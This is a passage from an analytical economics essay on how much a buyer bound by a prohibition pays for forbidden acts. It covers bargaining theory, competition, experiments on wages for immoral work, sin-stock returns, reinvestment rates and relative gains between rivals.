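These results suggest that a poor substitute helps the constrained buyer less than splitting the difference implies. In an earlier experiment by the same two economists, with fallbacks of 5% to 45% of the total, people who could exchange proposals responded to their fallbacks about 60% as much as the theory predicts. At that rate, the substitute worth 8 would lower the price from 20 to 17.6 rather than 16. The able buyer's fallback of 14 is more than half of the surplus of 20, so it is one of the exceptional cases. With a deadline, that buyer could expect to pay about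 13, so the premium would be close to the full 7.

### A prohibition the seller does not know about

Nash assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences. A seller that does not know about the prohibition may believe it faces an able buyer and charge accordingly.

Suppose the seller can make only one offer, and a fraction q of the buyers it meets are constrained by the prohibition. If it asks for 16, everyone accepts and it earns 6. If it asks for 30, only the constrained buyers accept, and it earns 20q on average. Asking for 30 therefore earns more only if q is above 30%. When q is lower than that, the seller asks for 16 and constrained buyers pay the same price as able ones. When q is higher, the seller asks for 30, so constrained buyers gain nothing from the trade, and able buyers refuse and spend 16 on something the seller could have done for 10.

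With more rounds of offers, a buyer can pretend to be able by holding out. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* analyses a bargainer who does not know which of two levels of patience the other side has. In its basic model, where some people may never move from their opening demand, the uninformed side gets almost exactly what it would get from an opponent known to be the more patient type. If hidden prohibitions work the same way, a seller unsure about a buyer would get little more than an able buyer pays. Holding out can lead to losses from delay, though. Chang studies a seller who knows neither the buyer's value for a good nor the buyer's outside option, and finds that the seller's most profitable arrangement sometimes delays the sale.

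A prohibition is hard to hide if the buyer publishes its rules. A request to buy can also reveal it. If the seller's cost were 18 instead of 10, a buyer allowed to do the act itself would do so for 16, so only a constrained buyer would ask. The seller could then charge 24, halfway between 18 and 30. But even a seller that knows about the prohibition may not know what substitutes the buyer has, and the buyer has an incentive to exaggerate how good they are.

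### Urgency, wealth and final offers

A prohibition costs a buyer more when the buyer is in a hurry. If the buyer is four times as impatient as the seller, the seller gets 80% of the surplus and a constrained buyer pays 26. An equally impatient able buyer still pays only 16 under the outside-option principle, because it can always do the job itself. The constrained buyer has given up that option, so its premium rises from 4 to 10. If the seller is four times as impatient as the buyer, both kinds of buyer pay 14 and the premium disappears.

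Wealth has little direct effect on the price. A poor seller gets more satisfaction from each unit of money than a rich buyer does, and has more reason to avoid the risk of ending up with nothing. Suppose each side values money by the logarithm of its wealth, so that equal percentage gains are equally valuable to it. If the buyer starts with 900 and the seller with 100, Nash's solution gives a price of about 19.8 instead of 20. The difference is small because the surplus is small compared with either fortune. Wealth could matter more through patience, if a seller with bills to pay cannot wait, or through the power to make a final offer.

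A side that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer gets the whole surplus. A seller in this position charges a refusing buyer 30 and an able buyer 16, so the premium is 14, the full value of the lost option. When the buyer makes the final offer, it pays 10 with or without a prohibition. But Binmore and colleagues, following the economist Thomas Schelling, doubt that people can often commit themselves to such an offer. The buyer knows that a seller whose "final" price of 30 has been turned down would still rather sell at 25 than not at all.

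A prohibition is also a commitment, since it limits what an agent can do later. It weakens the buyer's bargaining position by ruling out the alternative to a deal. A commitment to pay no more than a certain price would strengthen that position, and some buyers might make one.

### Creating the need

Nash's original theory rules out extortion by assuming that neither party can affect how well off the other is without the other's consent. If the talks fail, the buyer is as well off as if the seller did not exist. This gives a reasonable test for telling a sale from extortion. If the seller can make the buyer worse off for refusing, the buyer is paying at least partly to avoid that harm.

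Nash treated a more general case in a second paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. In the version that Binmore and colleagues describe, each side first makes a binding threat to carry out if they don't agree, and these threats become the fallbacks in the bargain. Suppose the seller threatens to harm the buyer by 12 units, at a loss of 2 to itself. The price for a refusing buyer rises from 20 to 25. Of this, 20 pays for the act and 5 pays for being left alone, the same 5 that the seller could have extracted with nothing to sell. The buyer still gains 5 compared with never having met the seller, so a trade can include some extortion and leave the victim better off.

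The same threat raises the able buyer's price by 5, from 13 to 18, so the premium is still 7. In this model, ordinary threats work no better against a constrained buyer than against an able one. They also depend on the seller being bound to carry them out, because otherwise it would have no reason to spend 2 on damage after the buyer refused.

The case is different when a seller creates the need for the forbidden act, for example by damaging something of the buyer's and then selling the repair. If the damage costs the seller 8 to cause and 10 to repair, it makes a profit of 2 on a refusing buyer, who pays 20 for the repair, but a loss on an able buyer, who would pay only 13 or 16. In this example, the sabotage is worthwhile only because of the prohibition. The seller does not have to make any threats, because the harm is already done and it is willing to sell the repair at any price above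 10.

Force can also be an outside option. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, adds to Rubinstein's game the option of imposing a settlement by legal, military or political power, at some cost. If we apply the outside-option principle, a seller that could net 15 by using force against the buyer would have to gain at least 15 from the deal, and the price would rise to 25. If force would net the seller less than the 10 it can get by bargaining, the option would not affect the price.

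Some cases are harder to classify. A seller might buy the only firm that makes the permitted substitute worth 12 and close it down. The refusing buyer's price would then rise to 20, from 14 or 18 depending on which rule applies. This leaves the buyer worse off without a deal, so the seller fails the test above, although most people would probably call this monopoly rather than extortion.

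## How competition among sellers limits the premium

The prices so far assumed a single seller. Suppose a second seller can perform the act at a cost of 12. If the first seller asks for 20, the second can offer 19 and still make a profit. The first can answer with 18, and the bidding continues until the price reaches 12, below which the second seller would lose money. The first seller, whose cost is 10, gets the job at 12 or slightly less. Open competition for one job therefore brings the price down to the second-lowest cost and limits the winner's profit to its cost advantage over its best rival, which is 2 here.

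In the running example, 12 happens to be the share-neutral price, so the seller still holds 10% of the two sides' combined wealth. The seller's share would have fallen to 9.9% with a rival at 11 and risen to 10.3% with a rival at 15. The seller loses share whenever its cost advantage over the rival is less than a tenth of the surplus.

The buyer may care about unconstrained agents as a group rather than about one seller. If the losing bidder also owns 100, the two sellers' combined share falls from 18.2% (200 out of 1,100) to 18.0% (202 out of 1,120) because the losing bidder gains nothing.

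Competition also removes the premium. An able buyer, which could do the act itself for 16, would pay 12, the same as a constrained buyer. The able buyer is in effect its own backup supplier at a cost of 16. The prohibition removes only that supplier, which makes no difference if a cheaper rival remains. If the only rival's cost were 18, the constrained buyer would pay 18 and the able buyer 16, a premium of 2. A rival with a cost above 20 would not help the constrained buyer, which could get a price of 20 by bargaining with the first seller alone.

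### What keeps the price above cost

The simplest reason a premium lasts is that few agents are able and willing to do the act, so the second-cheapest seller is much more expensive than the cheapest, or there is no second seller.

Several sellers with equal costs can still keep the price up if they agree not to undercut each other. Suppose two sellers with costs of 10 split the work equally at a high price. Either could cut its price slightly, take all the work for one year and double its profit, but the other would retaliate and the price would fall to 10 permanently. In the standard model, the agreement holds if next year's profit is worth at least half as much to each seller as this year's. With ten sellers, each has only a tenth of the work and gains much more by cheating, so next year's profit must be worth at least 90% as much. Collusion is therefore easiest in trades that most people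 refuse to enter, because those trades have few sellers.

Laws can raise the price in two ways, which affect profit differently. A limit on the number of licences keeps out lower-cost rivals, so the licensed sellers earn more. A ban that exposes every seller to an expected penalty of 6 raises two sellers' costs from 10 and 12 to 16 and 18. The price rises from 12 to 18, but the lower-cost seller's profit is still 2, because the increase only covers the expected penalty.

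A buyer's desire for secrecy also protects sellers from competition. A buyer that is ashamed of the purchase may not want to ask several sellers for quotes, because each would learn what the buyer wants. In the running example, finding the second seller saves the buyer 8, so a buyer that would give up more than 8 to avoid telling another person will stay with the first seller and pay 20.

### When buyers need reluctant sellers

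A premium can also survive competition among many sellers if the most willing sellers can't do all the work. Suppose five buyers each need one act a year, and each seller can perform only one. The act takes every seller 10 units' worth of time and materials, but most dislike doing it and want something extra. The six sellers' reservation prices are 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20.

Five of the six sellers will find work. None of the five can charge more than 20, because the sixth would then undercut them, and none needs to charge less. This extends the rule of the second-lowest cost to five jobs, so the price equals the reservation price of the cheapest seller left out.

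| Seller's reservation price | Money gained at a price of 20 | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 14 | 10 | 6 |
| 16 | 10 | 4 |
| 18 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 (left out) | 0 | 0 |

Rent is income above the minimum a seller would have accepted. The seller with no qualms earns the most rent because other people's reluctance sets the price it receives.

Rent understates how much the trade shifts wealth. The seller with a reservation price of 18 is only slightly happier for taking the job, but it is 10 units richer, because its moral discomfort doesn't reduce the money it keeps. The five sellers together gain 50 in money, and so do the five buyers. Each side therefore gets half of the monetary surplus, as when one buyer bargained with one seller, even though the sellers now compete.

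If the buyers could do the act themselves for 16, none would pay more than that. The constrained buyers pay 4 more per act to every seller, including those who would have worked for 10.

### Wages in work that people consider immoral

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that actors, opera singers and dancers were highly paid because performing for money was disreputable, which kept people out of the profession. He predicted that if public opinion changed, more people would apply and competition would quickly reduce the pay. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) quote and test Smith's account in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*.

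In the model, a worker subtracts from the wage both the effort the job takes and their own aversion to wrongdoing multiplied by how immoral the job seems. The worker accepts the job if the remainder is at least as good as the alternative. The model predicts that jobs people consider immoral will pay more if enough workers mind, and that the workers who mind least will take them.

To find out which jobs people consider immoral, the researchers picked 20 Swiss industries and had 177 students rate them from very moral to very immoral. Because their own choice of industries might have favoured their theory, they also asked research assistants who did not know the study's purpose to pick 50. A group of 45 students and a broadly representative sample of 303 people rated the second list, and the two groups largely agreed. The assistants had expected poor ratings for weapons manufacture, tobacco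 wholesaling, credit granting and two kinds of meat processing.

The researchers then compared the ratings with hourly wages from the Swiss Labour Force Survey for 2010 to 2016, using 32,638 observations for the first list and 47,935 for the second. They adjusted for workers' age, gender, nationality, experience and managerial duties, and for the location, size and sales of the business or industry. In the first list, an industry rated one standard deviation more immoral than another paid 14.8% more. In the second list, the difference was 7.4% with the students' ratings and 9.1% with the representative sample's.

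These figures show a correlation, and lenders and arms makers may pay well for reasons that the adjustments miss. The wages are also industry averages, and many people in these industries do nothing objectionable themselves. To isolate the effect of immorality, Schneider and colleagues created laboratory labour markets in which jobs differed only morally.

In the first experiment, 240 participants in Zurich worked as advisers in markets of six. An adviser wrote a recommendation to a client, who had to choose one of ten options without knowing what they did. Nine options paid the client one franc and added a child's malaria treatment to a donation to UNICEF. The tenth paid nothing and removed one treatment from the donation. In some markets the job was to recommend one of the nine good options, while in others it was to recommend the tenth and state in writing that it would save the most children.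 Clients followed the advice 84% of the time.

Over 15 rounds, workers named the wages they wanted and computer-run firms hired the cheapest. Pay for honest advice settled near 2.90 francs, about the level predicted for workers who care only about money. Pay for harmful advice was 2.58 francs higher on average, and the gap grew over time. Everyone could see who was working and how much they had earned, so those who stayed out saw others collect the higher wages round after round.

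Before the market opened, the participants played a game in which they could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die, at a possible cost to a partner and the donation. The researchers classified the 66 people who lied only for their own gain as less concerned with morality. In the markets for harmful advice, they asked for work 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the others, and were 27 percentage points more likely to have a job. The two groups behaved almost identically in the markets for honest advice.

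Schneider and colleagues conclude that the premium overcompensates the least moral workers, who barely minded the job but received a wage that was high because others did mind. This overcompensation is the rent in the table above.

The study measures how much reluctance among potential sellers can add to the price. This premium is different from the one that a buyer's own prohibition creates, because an employer with no scruples also has to pay the higher wage unless it can do the work itself. A constrained buyer cannot avoid paying it.

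### Keeping out of it or preventing the harm

Workers who turn down an immoral job might want to prevent the harm or only to have no part in it. In the first experiment, refusing served both aims, because an unfilled job meant one fewer client received bad advice. Schneider and colleagues designed a second experiment, with 354 participants, to separate the two motives.

This time the number of harmful jobs was fixed at four a round. If people demanded more than 15 francs, computer-run workers took the jobs, so refusing could not prevent any harm. Each job involved choosing a false statement that played down gun deaths among American children, to be shown to people in the United States. It also moved money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun regulation. A worker could give up 0.20 francs to reduce the net transfer from 1.20 francs to 0.80.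 The computer-run workers never did this, so anyone who wanted to limit the harm had a reason to take the job.

The more scrupulous participants asked for the work in 79% of cases, compared with 97% for the less scrupulous. When they did ask, they wanted 1.98 francs on average, while the less scrupulous wanted 1.13. They were 21.5 percentage points less likely to have one of the jobs. One person asked to leave the session, giving up substantial earnings, despite knowing that this would not change the donations.

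The wage for harmful work was about half a franc higher than in markets for neutral work. Other jobs in the experiment paid a worker 1.10 francs for the first in a round and 0.50 for the second, so taking one harmful job meant giving up 0.50, and taking a second meant giving up another 1.10. Four workers willing to do harmful jobs could have kept the wage near 0.50. With fewer, someone had to take two and wanted at least 1.10 for the second. The wage averaged 0.95 in the last five rounds.

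A third set of markets replaced the bad job with a good one, in which workers sent a true statement and moved money towards the gun-safety charity. If workers had cared mainly about consequences, they would have found the two kinds of work equally attractive, since both let them improve the outcome by 0.40 francs at the same cost. But wages in the good job were no different from those in neutral work, and scrupulous people were no more likely to take it. The desire to avoid bad work affected the market much more than any desire to do good work.

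People who act this way resemble the constrained agents of the running example. The experiment does not show whether they were following a principle or protecting their image, because their photographs appeared next to their job records.

When scrupulous workers avoid a harmful job, the people it harms are worse off, because those workers were the most likely to soften the harm. Across the harmful and the good jobs, scrupulous workers made the sacrifice of 0.20 francs 40% of the time, compared with 16% for the others. Unexpectedly, people hired for the harmful job made the sacrifice 17 percentage points more often than people hired for the good one. Higher pay may have made them more generous, since the gap shrank to 10 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for wages.

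### The return on sin stocks

Investors can also refuse to take part in an industry. If many of them will not own tobacco companies, the remaining investors have to hold more tobacco shares than they would otherwise choose, which exposes them to more risk from a single industry. They will do so only if the shares are cheaper, which raises the expected return for the same profits. This extra return is the financial counterpart of the wage premium.

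Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, looked for the premium in the shares of American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Institutions that have to answer to the public, such as pension funds and universities, held fewer of these shares than of shares in comparable companies. Mutual funds and independent investment advisers, including hedge funds, did not. Overall, institutions owned about 23% of one of these companies, compared with 28% of a comparable company.

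From 1965 to 2006, sin stocks returned 0.26% a month more than comparable companies after adjusting for standard measures of risk, or 0.29% by another method. The gap was still 0.21% a month, or 2.5% a year, without the tobacco companies, whose returns might have been higher because investors misjudged how the lawsuits against them would end. The gap was also about 2.5% a year in Canada and seven large European markets. Sin companies' shares were 15% to 20% cheaper than other firms' relative to measures such as the book value of their assets.

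Investors with no objection to these industries could in theory buy the shares until the bargain disappeared. Hong and Kacperczyk argue that too few of them have the money and the tolerance for risk to do so. Shareholders in a shunned company also face a greater risk of lawsuits, so part of the extra return may be compensation for that risk rather than rent.

Other estimates of the premium vary greatly with the adjustments. *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk* cites one study in which sin stocks returned 19% a year between 1970 and 2007, compared with about 8% for the market, and another that put the disadvantage of holding accepted instead of shunned stocks at 2.6% a year between 1991 and 2007. Most of the raw gap in the first study probably has causes other than shunning.

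Blitz and Fabozzi argued in 2017 that none of the excess return on sin stocks comes from investors avoiding them. Sin companies tend to be very profitable and to invest cautiously, and companies with those traits have had high returns in every industry. After Blitz and Fabozzi adjusted for this, the excess return disappeared. If they are right, an investor who avoids tobacco can do just as well by buying other profitable, cautious companies. In the terms of the running example, these companies are a good permitted substitute, so the prohibition costs the investor nothing. Sin stocks kept beating the market from 2009 to 2018, but this doesn't settle the question, because the companies may have remained profitable.

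Even if the whole 2.5% a year is a reward for being willing to own these companies, its effect on shares of total wealth is modest. Someone who held only sin stocks and reinvested everything would double their wealth relative to other investors in 28 years. Someone with 5% of their money in sin stocks would gain 0.125 percentage points a year and take about 550 years to do the same.

### Entry

High prices attract new sellers. Suppose ten sellers each perform ten acts a year and charge 20 for an act that costs them 10. Others join, and the price falls to 10. At that price, buyers might want 150 acts a year instead of 100, which is enough work for fifteen sellers. The cost of 10 includes ordinary pay for a seller's time, so sellers now earn no more than they would in another trade, but there are 50% more of them. If demand keeps growing, the number of sellers will grow too, with the price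 still at cost.

A buyer that watches only the price would miss this. Whether it matters depends on where the new sellers come from. If they never objected to the act, the number of unconstrained agents is unchanged, and more of them are selling. If they used to refuse but changed their minds, they add their wealth to the unconstrained side. In the running example, if ten people who own 5 each leave the constrained side, the unconstrained side's wealth rises from 100 to 150. Its share rises from 10% to 15% before any sale, whereas a single purchase cannot raise it above 11.8%.

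The laboratory results suggest that people who firmly refuse harmful work do not give in quickly. In the first experiment by Schneider and colleagues, about a fifth of the more scrupulous workers never asked for harmful work in 15 rounds, although they could have asked for up to 50 francs. The difference between the two groups did not shrink as the rounds went on. Higher pay brought in people with weak scruples, as the model predicts. But a laboratory session is a poor guide to how people might act after years of seeing colleagues get rich, or to how the next generation will choose its work. Organisations are also easier to multiply than people, since investors can found a new firm without changing anyone's mind about the act, as long as they can find willing staff.

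A falling price can be a mixed sign for a constrained buyer, as Smith's prediction about opera singers implies. The price may fall because existing sellers are competing harder, which helps the buyer keep its share. It may also fall because fewer people object to the work, in which case the buyer saves money on each purchase but fewer people follow its rule.

### "Someone else will do it"

People who take such work often say that refusing would achieve nothing, because someone else would do it. In the running example this is nearly true. If the seller with a cost of 10 refuses on principle, the one with a cost of 12 does the job. But the refusal raises the price to the next rival's cost, or to whatever the remaining seller can bargain for, and some buyers might then drop out. The excuse is completely true only if an equally cheap replacement is available or if buyers will pay any price.

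If competition makes this excuse more persuasive, it should make sellers less ethical. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) argue that in many markets it does not. In their model, each seller chooses a price and how ethically to behave. They focus especially on customers who prefer the less ethical product, such as a dictator buying weapons or an employee who wants a false sick note. The seller cares about profit and, to some degree, about consequences.

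Suppose a seller could perform the act in a gentler way that costs 3 more, and would itself pay 4 to avoid the additional harm. Being gentle leaves the seller better off by 1 on each sale, whether the price is 28 or 18. Competition lowers the price but does not change this comparison. The general condition is

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

Here a is how ethically the seller behaves, W′(a) is the benefit to society, per sale, of behaving slightly better, and α is the weight the seller gives to that benefit. The right side contains the extra cost of better behaviour, c′(a), and the amount by which it reduces what customers will pay, φ′(a). The strength of competition does not appear in the equation.

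Dewatripont and Tirole's irrelevance result is that, under certain conditions, stronger competition does not change sellers' incentive to behave scrupulously. Stronger competition means that a scrupulous seller loses more customers, which increases the incentive to abandon scruples. But it also reduces the profit on each customer, which weakens that incentive. The two effects cancel out exactly if sellers can adjust their prices freely, if the cost of behaving well is proportional to sales, and if sellers care about the harm in proportion to how much they sell.

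The result fails when a seller has no profit left to give up. The gentle method costs 13, so at a price of 12 the seller loses 1 on every sale. The seller may think the loss worthwhile but will eventually run out of funds. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when competition is very intense and customers prefer the less ethical product, all sellers end up behaving like the least ethical one. If every supplier is a non-profit, a single profit-seeking entrant is enough to bring the others down to its standard. They point to evidence that non-profit hospitals facing more competition from profit-seeking ones put more weight on financial results in setting managers' pay and deciding whether to replace them.

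It also fails if a regulator, for example, fixes the price. A doctor who cannot lower the fee can compete for patients who want sick notes only by being more willing to sign them.

The irrelevance result does not cover agents who object to an act in itself, with the same strength however many times they would perform it. Suppose such a seller would give up at most 100 to keep its rule against the act, and each sale that breaks the rule would earn it 2. It will keep the rule if it could make up to 50 of these sales, and break it if it could make more. Dewatripont and Tirole find that the effect of competition in this case depends on how much each firm sells. New entrants who divide up the same customers make the rule easier to keep, while tougher competition that increases each firm's sales makes it harder. A constrained agent as defined here would keep its rule at any sales volume.

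Critics have questioned how widely the result applies. Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, consider customers who prefer ethical products and find that competition can still drive out the most ethical sellers. As profits approach zero, a firm's behaviour comes to depend only on its customers' wishes, not its own scruples. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, drop the assumption that customers can see how each firm behaves. If customers know only the industry average, one firm among ten gets a tenth of the credit for behaving well, so firms behave worse as their number grows. If customers want bad behaviour, the effect reverses, because a firm that cuts corners gets only a tenth of the reward. Competition among anonymous sellers could therefore make them slightly more scrupulous in a market for forbidden acts.

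Experiments differ in how many people accept the excuse. Dewatripont and Tirole cite one by Falk, Neuber and Szech in which people could either take €10 or save a laboratory mouse. When a mouse would live only if eight people all gave up the money, one person's sacrifice would probably be wasted, and many more took the €10 than when they decided alone. People who care about consequences should behave this way. But in the gun experiment, many workers refused even though refusing could not prevent anything.

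Social norms may explain part of the difference. Bartling and Özdemir found that people rely on the excuse less when there is a strong norm against the act. In the gun experiment, everyone could also see who had taken the work. If norms are the reason, a premium should last longest where taking the job is a public disgrace, and fade where sellers can work unseen or few people disapprove.

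## Whether the buyer's gain offsets what its rival receives

The price determines how much money each side gains from a forbidden act, but the effect on their shares also depends on how much of that gain they reinvest. A seller that spends its whole fee on a holiday is no richer the following year. The calculations so far assumed that both sides reinvest the same fraction of their gains, but many buyers and sellers will reinvest different fractions.

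### The break-even test

A side's reinvestment rate is the fraction of a gain that it uses for further growth and does not consume. Let s_c be the constrained buyer's rate and s_u the unconstrained seller's. The buyer keeps its share of the total only if

s_c × (buyer's gain / buyer's wealth) ≥ s_u × (seller's gain / seller's wealth)

At a price of 20 in the running example, the buyer gains 1.1% of its wealth and the seller gains 10%. To keep its share of wealth, the buyer therefore has to reinvest nine times as large a fraction of its gain as the seller does. Even if the buyer reinvests its whole gain, its share falls unless the seller consumes at least eight-ninths of its gain.

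Differences in thrift also move the share-neutral price, though not very far unless they are large.

| Seller reinvests | Buyer reinvests | Share-neutral price | Seller's long-run share with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 12.0 | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 11.1 | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 13.6 | 33% |
| 11% | 100% | 20.0 | 10% |

The last column applies when the two sides trade every year and the surplus stays a constant fraction σ of their combined wealth, W. Each year the seller adds s_uβσW to its wealth and the buyer adds s_c(1 − β)σW. The seller's share of the total stops changing when it equals the seller's part of everything the trade adds:

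long-run share = s_uβ / (s_uβ + s_c(1 − β))

If both reinvest at the same rate, the seller's eventual share of the wealth equals β, its share of the surplus. If they split the surplus equally but the seller reinvests everything and the buyer only half, the seller ends up with 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds, of the wealth.

The difference takes a long time to show. With σ at 1% a year, a seller that starts with 10% of the wealth has 33% after 69 years if the buyer reinvests half its gains, and 30% if the buyer reinvests all of them. The seller overtakes the buyer after about 163 years in the first case and never quite catches up in the second.

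A buyer that consumes half its gains from this trade may well consume half its other income too. Suppose both sides earn 5% a year from other business, so that, excluding the trade, the seller's wealth grows by 5% and the buyer's by 2.5%. The seller's share then approaches 92% instead of 67%. Without the trade, the seller's share would approach 100%. The trade now slows the buyer's decline because it gives the buyer an income that grows with the combined economy. But a buyer with 8% of the wealth would spend about an eighth of everything it owned on forbidden acts each year. It would probably buy less, and its share would fall further.

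### The most patient household

Frank Ramsey conjectured in the 1920s that if some households are permanently more patient than others, the most patient will eventually own all the capital. Becker proved this under certain conditions in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980).

The result comes from the falling return on capital. A household saves as long as the return exceeds the rate at which it discounts the future, and runs down its savings when the return is lower. Suppose a patient household discounts the future at 2% a year and an impatient one at 4%. As both save, capital becomes more plentiful and earns less. When the return reaches 4%, the impatient household stops saving. The patient one continues, which pushes the return below 4%, so the impatient household starts to spend its capital. Eventually the return falls to 2% and the patient household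 owns all the capital.

This requires households, or families that plan as one, to last forever and each to keep its own discount rate however rich it becomes. They must also earn the same return, foresee the future correctly and be unable to borrow against future wages. The impatient household keeps those wages, so it loses its capital but not all of its income.

*Pareto-Optima for a Generalized Ramsey Model* (2019) points to two variants in which the most patient household does not take everything. In Lucas and Stokey's, households can become less patient as they grow richer. In Sarte's, progressive taxes reduce the return that rich households keep.

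Becker's result holds whether or not anyone sells a forbidden act. An impatient buyer would lose ground to a patient seller even if the two never traded. A patient buyer can avoid falling behind despite paying too much, most easily if its yearly purchase stays the same size.

A prohibition doesn't obviously make an agent impatient, since it restricts what the agent does, not when it consumes. But the "locusts" that worry Carlsmith want only growth, so they would reinvest everything. An agent with other aims can match them only by postponing whatever it wants the wealth for.

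### More people or richer people

Gains from trade can also support a larger population instead of raising income per person. A group's share of wealth may therefore be quite different from its share of population.

Galor and Mountford (2008), in *Trading Population for Productivity*, argue that trade between rich and poor countries worked this way over the past two centuries. In their theory, parents choose how many children to have and how many of them to educate, and an educated child takes more of a parent's time. When trade opens, the technologically advanced country specialises in manufacturing, which needs skilled workers. Skills pay better there, so parents have fewer children and educate more of them. The other country specialises in farming, where schooling pays less, so parents have more children and give them less education. Total output could grow equally fast in both countries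 while income per person grew much faster in the advanced country.

To test the theory, Galor and Mountford compared 132 countries, 24 of them members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. They measured trade as a fraction of national income in 1985 and births per woman over the next five years, adjusting for income and infant mortality. Countries that trade a lot may differ in other ways that affect family size, so they used the amount of trade expected from a country's geography, such as its distance from possible partners and whether it has a coast.

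More trade was associated with more births outside the OECD and fewer inside it. Galor and Mountford say that doubling a non-OECD country's trade share adds 0.7 children per woman, but 0.7 is their coefficient on the logarithm of the trade share, so doubling the share adds about 0.5, compared with an average of 4.8 in those countries. Inside the OECD, where the average was 1.8, the same calculation gives a fall of about 0.1. In a smaller sample of 97 countries, doubling the trade share reduced the five-year rise in average schooling by about 0.2 years outside the OECD and increased it by about the same amount inside.

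Some of these estimates are fragile. The effect on births within the OECD loses statistical significance without Luxembourg, and the effect on schooling outside the OECD loses it after adjusting for countries' population and area. The contrast in births between the two groups of countries is much more stable.

Galor and Mountford also compare Britain and India. In the nineteenth century, Britain sold manufactured goods to India and bought raw materials and other primary products. Between 1800 and 1860, an index of industrial output per person rose from 16 to 64 in Britain and fell from 6 to 3 in India. School enrolment among English ten-year-olds rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, while only about 10% of people in Bengal could read in 1917. But Britain ruled India for much of this time, and Galor and Mountford accept that colonial power may have shaped what each country produced. So the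 comparison is weak evidence about trade between parties who are free to refuse.

To illustrate the distinction with the running example, suppose the buyer's side has 90 people and the seller's side has 10, and each person has 10 units of wealth. After 69 years of trade at σ = 1% and an equal split, the buyer's side has 1,400 units and the seller's side has 600.

| | Seller's share of wealth | Seller's share of people |
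|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| Seller's side grows to 60 people, buyer's side stays at 90 | 30% | 40% |
| Seller's side stays at 10 people, buyer's side grows to 140 | 30% | 7% |

If the two sides compete for votes, the case in the second row is much worse for the buyer than the case in the third. If they compete at an auction, the two cases are about equally bad. If Galor and Mountford are right about countries, trade may tend to make sellers of unskilled work more numerous and sellers of work that needs long training richer.

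### When the seller could become an enemy

The buyer may have a more urgent reason to care about its share if the seller could one day attack it. This is the realists' worry about relative gains. According to *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer, 2009), Kenneth Waltz derives it from the assumption that states want above all to survive. He infers that they will try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals to improve their chances of survival.

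Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, objects to treating concern about relative gains as a preference. In his model, states with the same preferences can behave differently because their circumstances differ. A state has to worry about its partner's gain if the partner could use force to exploit an advantage without losing much, but it can ignore the difference in gains if the losses from war would be too great for anyone to start one.

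Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, explains Powell's objection with a comparison to economics. Economists assume that firms maximise profit under both monopoly and competition, and attribute their different behaviour to the different markets. On this view, the weight k that Grieco's formula puts on a partner's larger gain needs explaining and depends on conditions such as whether attacking is easier than defending.

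Extending the running example shows how circumstances can set the weight. Suppose the buyer and the seller will later divide some prize, such as disputed territory, in proportion to their wealth. If the buyer pays a price of 20, it gains 10 now but loses 0.78% of the prize later. The purchase is worthwhile unless the prize is worth more than 1,275, which is more than everything the two own today. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that they will compete for the prize, that threshold rises to 12,750. At a price of 13, the buyer gains 17 and loses about 0.1% of the prize, so even if they are certain to compete, the purchase is worthwhile unless the prize is worth more than 17,000.

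Most buyers would pass this test easily, but those who expect their values to compete for the resources of distant stars would not, because they think those resources are vastly larger than anything anyone owns now.

Miller also argues that when two states bargain over something divisible, such as a border, every gain is relative, because more for one means less for the other. In the running example, this is true of the price, which divides a fixed surplus of 20, but not of the decision to trade, which creates that surplus.

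### Other rivals and the historical record

Snidal argues that relative gains matter less when there are more competitors. His argument applies in the running example once outsiders own more than 800, because a purchase at 20 then raises the buyer's share of all wealth. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco replies that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. He finds Powell's model more constructive but says it leaves out other reasons for states to be sensitive to relative gains. Gaining on everyone else will do little to reassure a buyer that fears one particular seller.

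Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, examined how governments treated dangerous rivals, using Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second. He concluded that relative gains are not very important when there are several great powers, partly because alliances can shift and a state can seldom make itself safer by cutting off one partner. He also criticised earlier studies for mistaking policies meant to promote prosperity for policies meant to protect security.

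The British case fits this conclusion. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022) recount in *Prudence versus predation and the gains from trade* that German industry used raw materials from Britain's colonies and financing from London banks. British shipbuilders bought German sheet metal, and the British military bought German optical equipment and khaki dye. Trade between the two countries nearly doubled after 1900 and was still growing when the war began, although Britain had been preparing for a possible war since 1912.

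The American case is harder to classify. In the late 1930s Japan imported 90% of its oil, about two-thirds of it from the United States. Between 1939 and 1941 the United States cut its trade with Japan by more than half and doubled its own military spending. Garfinkel and co-authors think it restricted trade to keep its advantage over a dependent rival. After the war, many American officials thought they should have cut off Japan sooner, and they moved quickly to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc. Both of Liberman's rivalries ended in war, so governments may have been wrong if they gave relative gains little weight.

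A state can spend part of its gain from trade on defence instead of refusing to trade. Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, argues that a state is better off trading as long as it does not have to spend its whole gain on arms. This is usually true unless the gains are divided very unequally or states spend a large fraction of them on the military.

Whether the buyer's gain can offset the seller's depends on the price and on the ratio of weapons the buyer has to maintain. At a price of 20, each side gains 10. If the buyer only needs to match the seller's new weapons one for one, its gain is always enough. At a price of 28, the buyer gains 2 and the seller gains 18, so matching uses up the buyer's gain once the seller spends a ninth of its own on arms. Keeping a nine-to-one advantage is much more expensive, because the buyer must add nine weapons for each one the seller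 adds. Even at a price of 20, the buyer's gain would cover this only if the seller spent no more than a ninth of its gain on arms.

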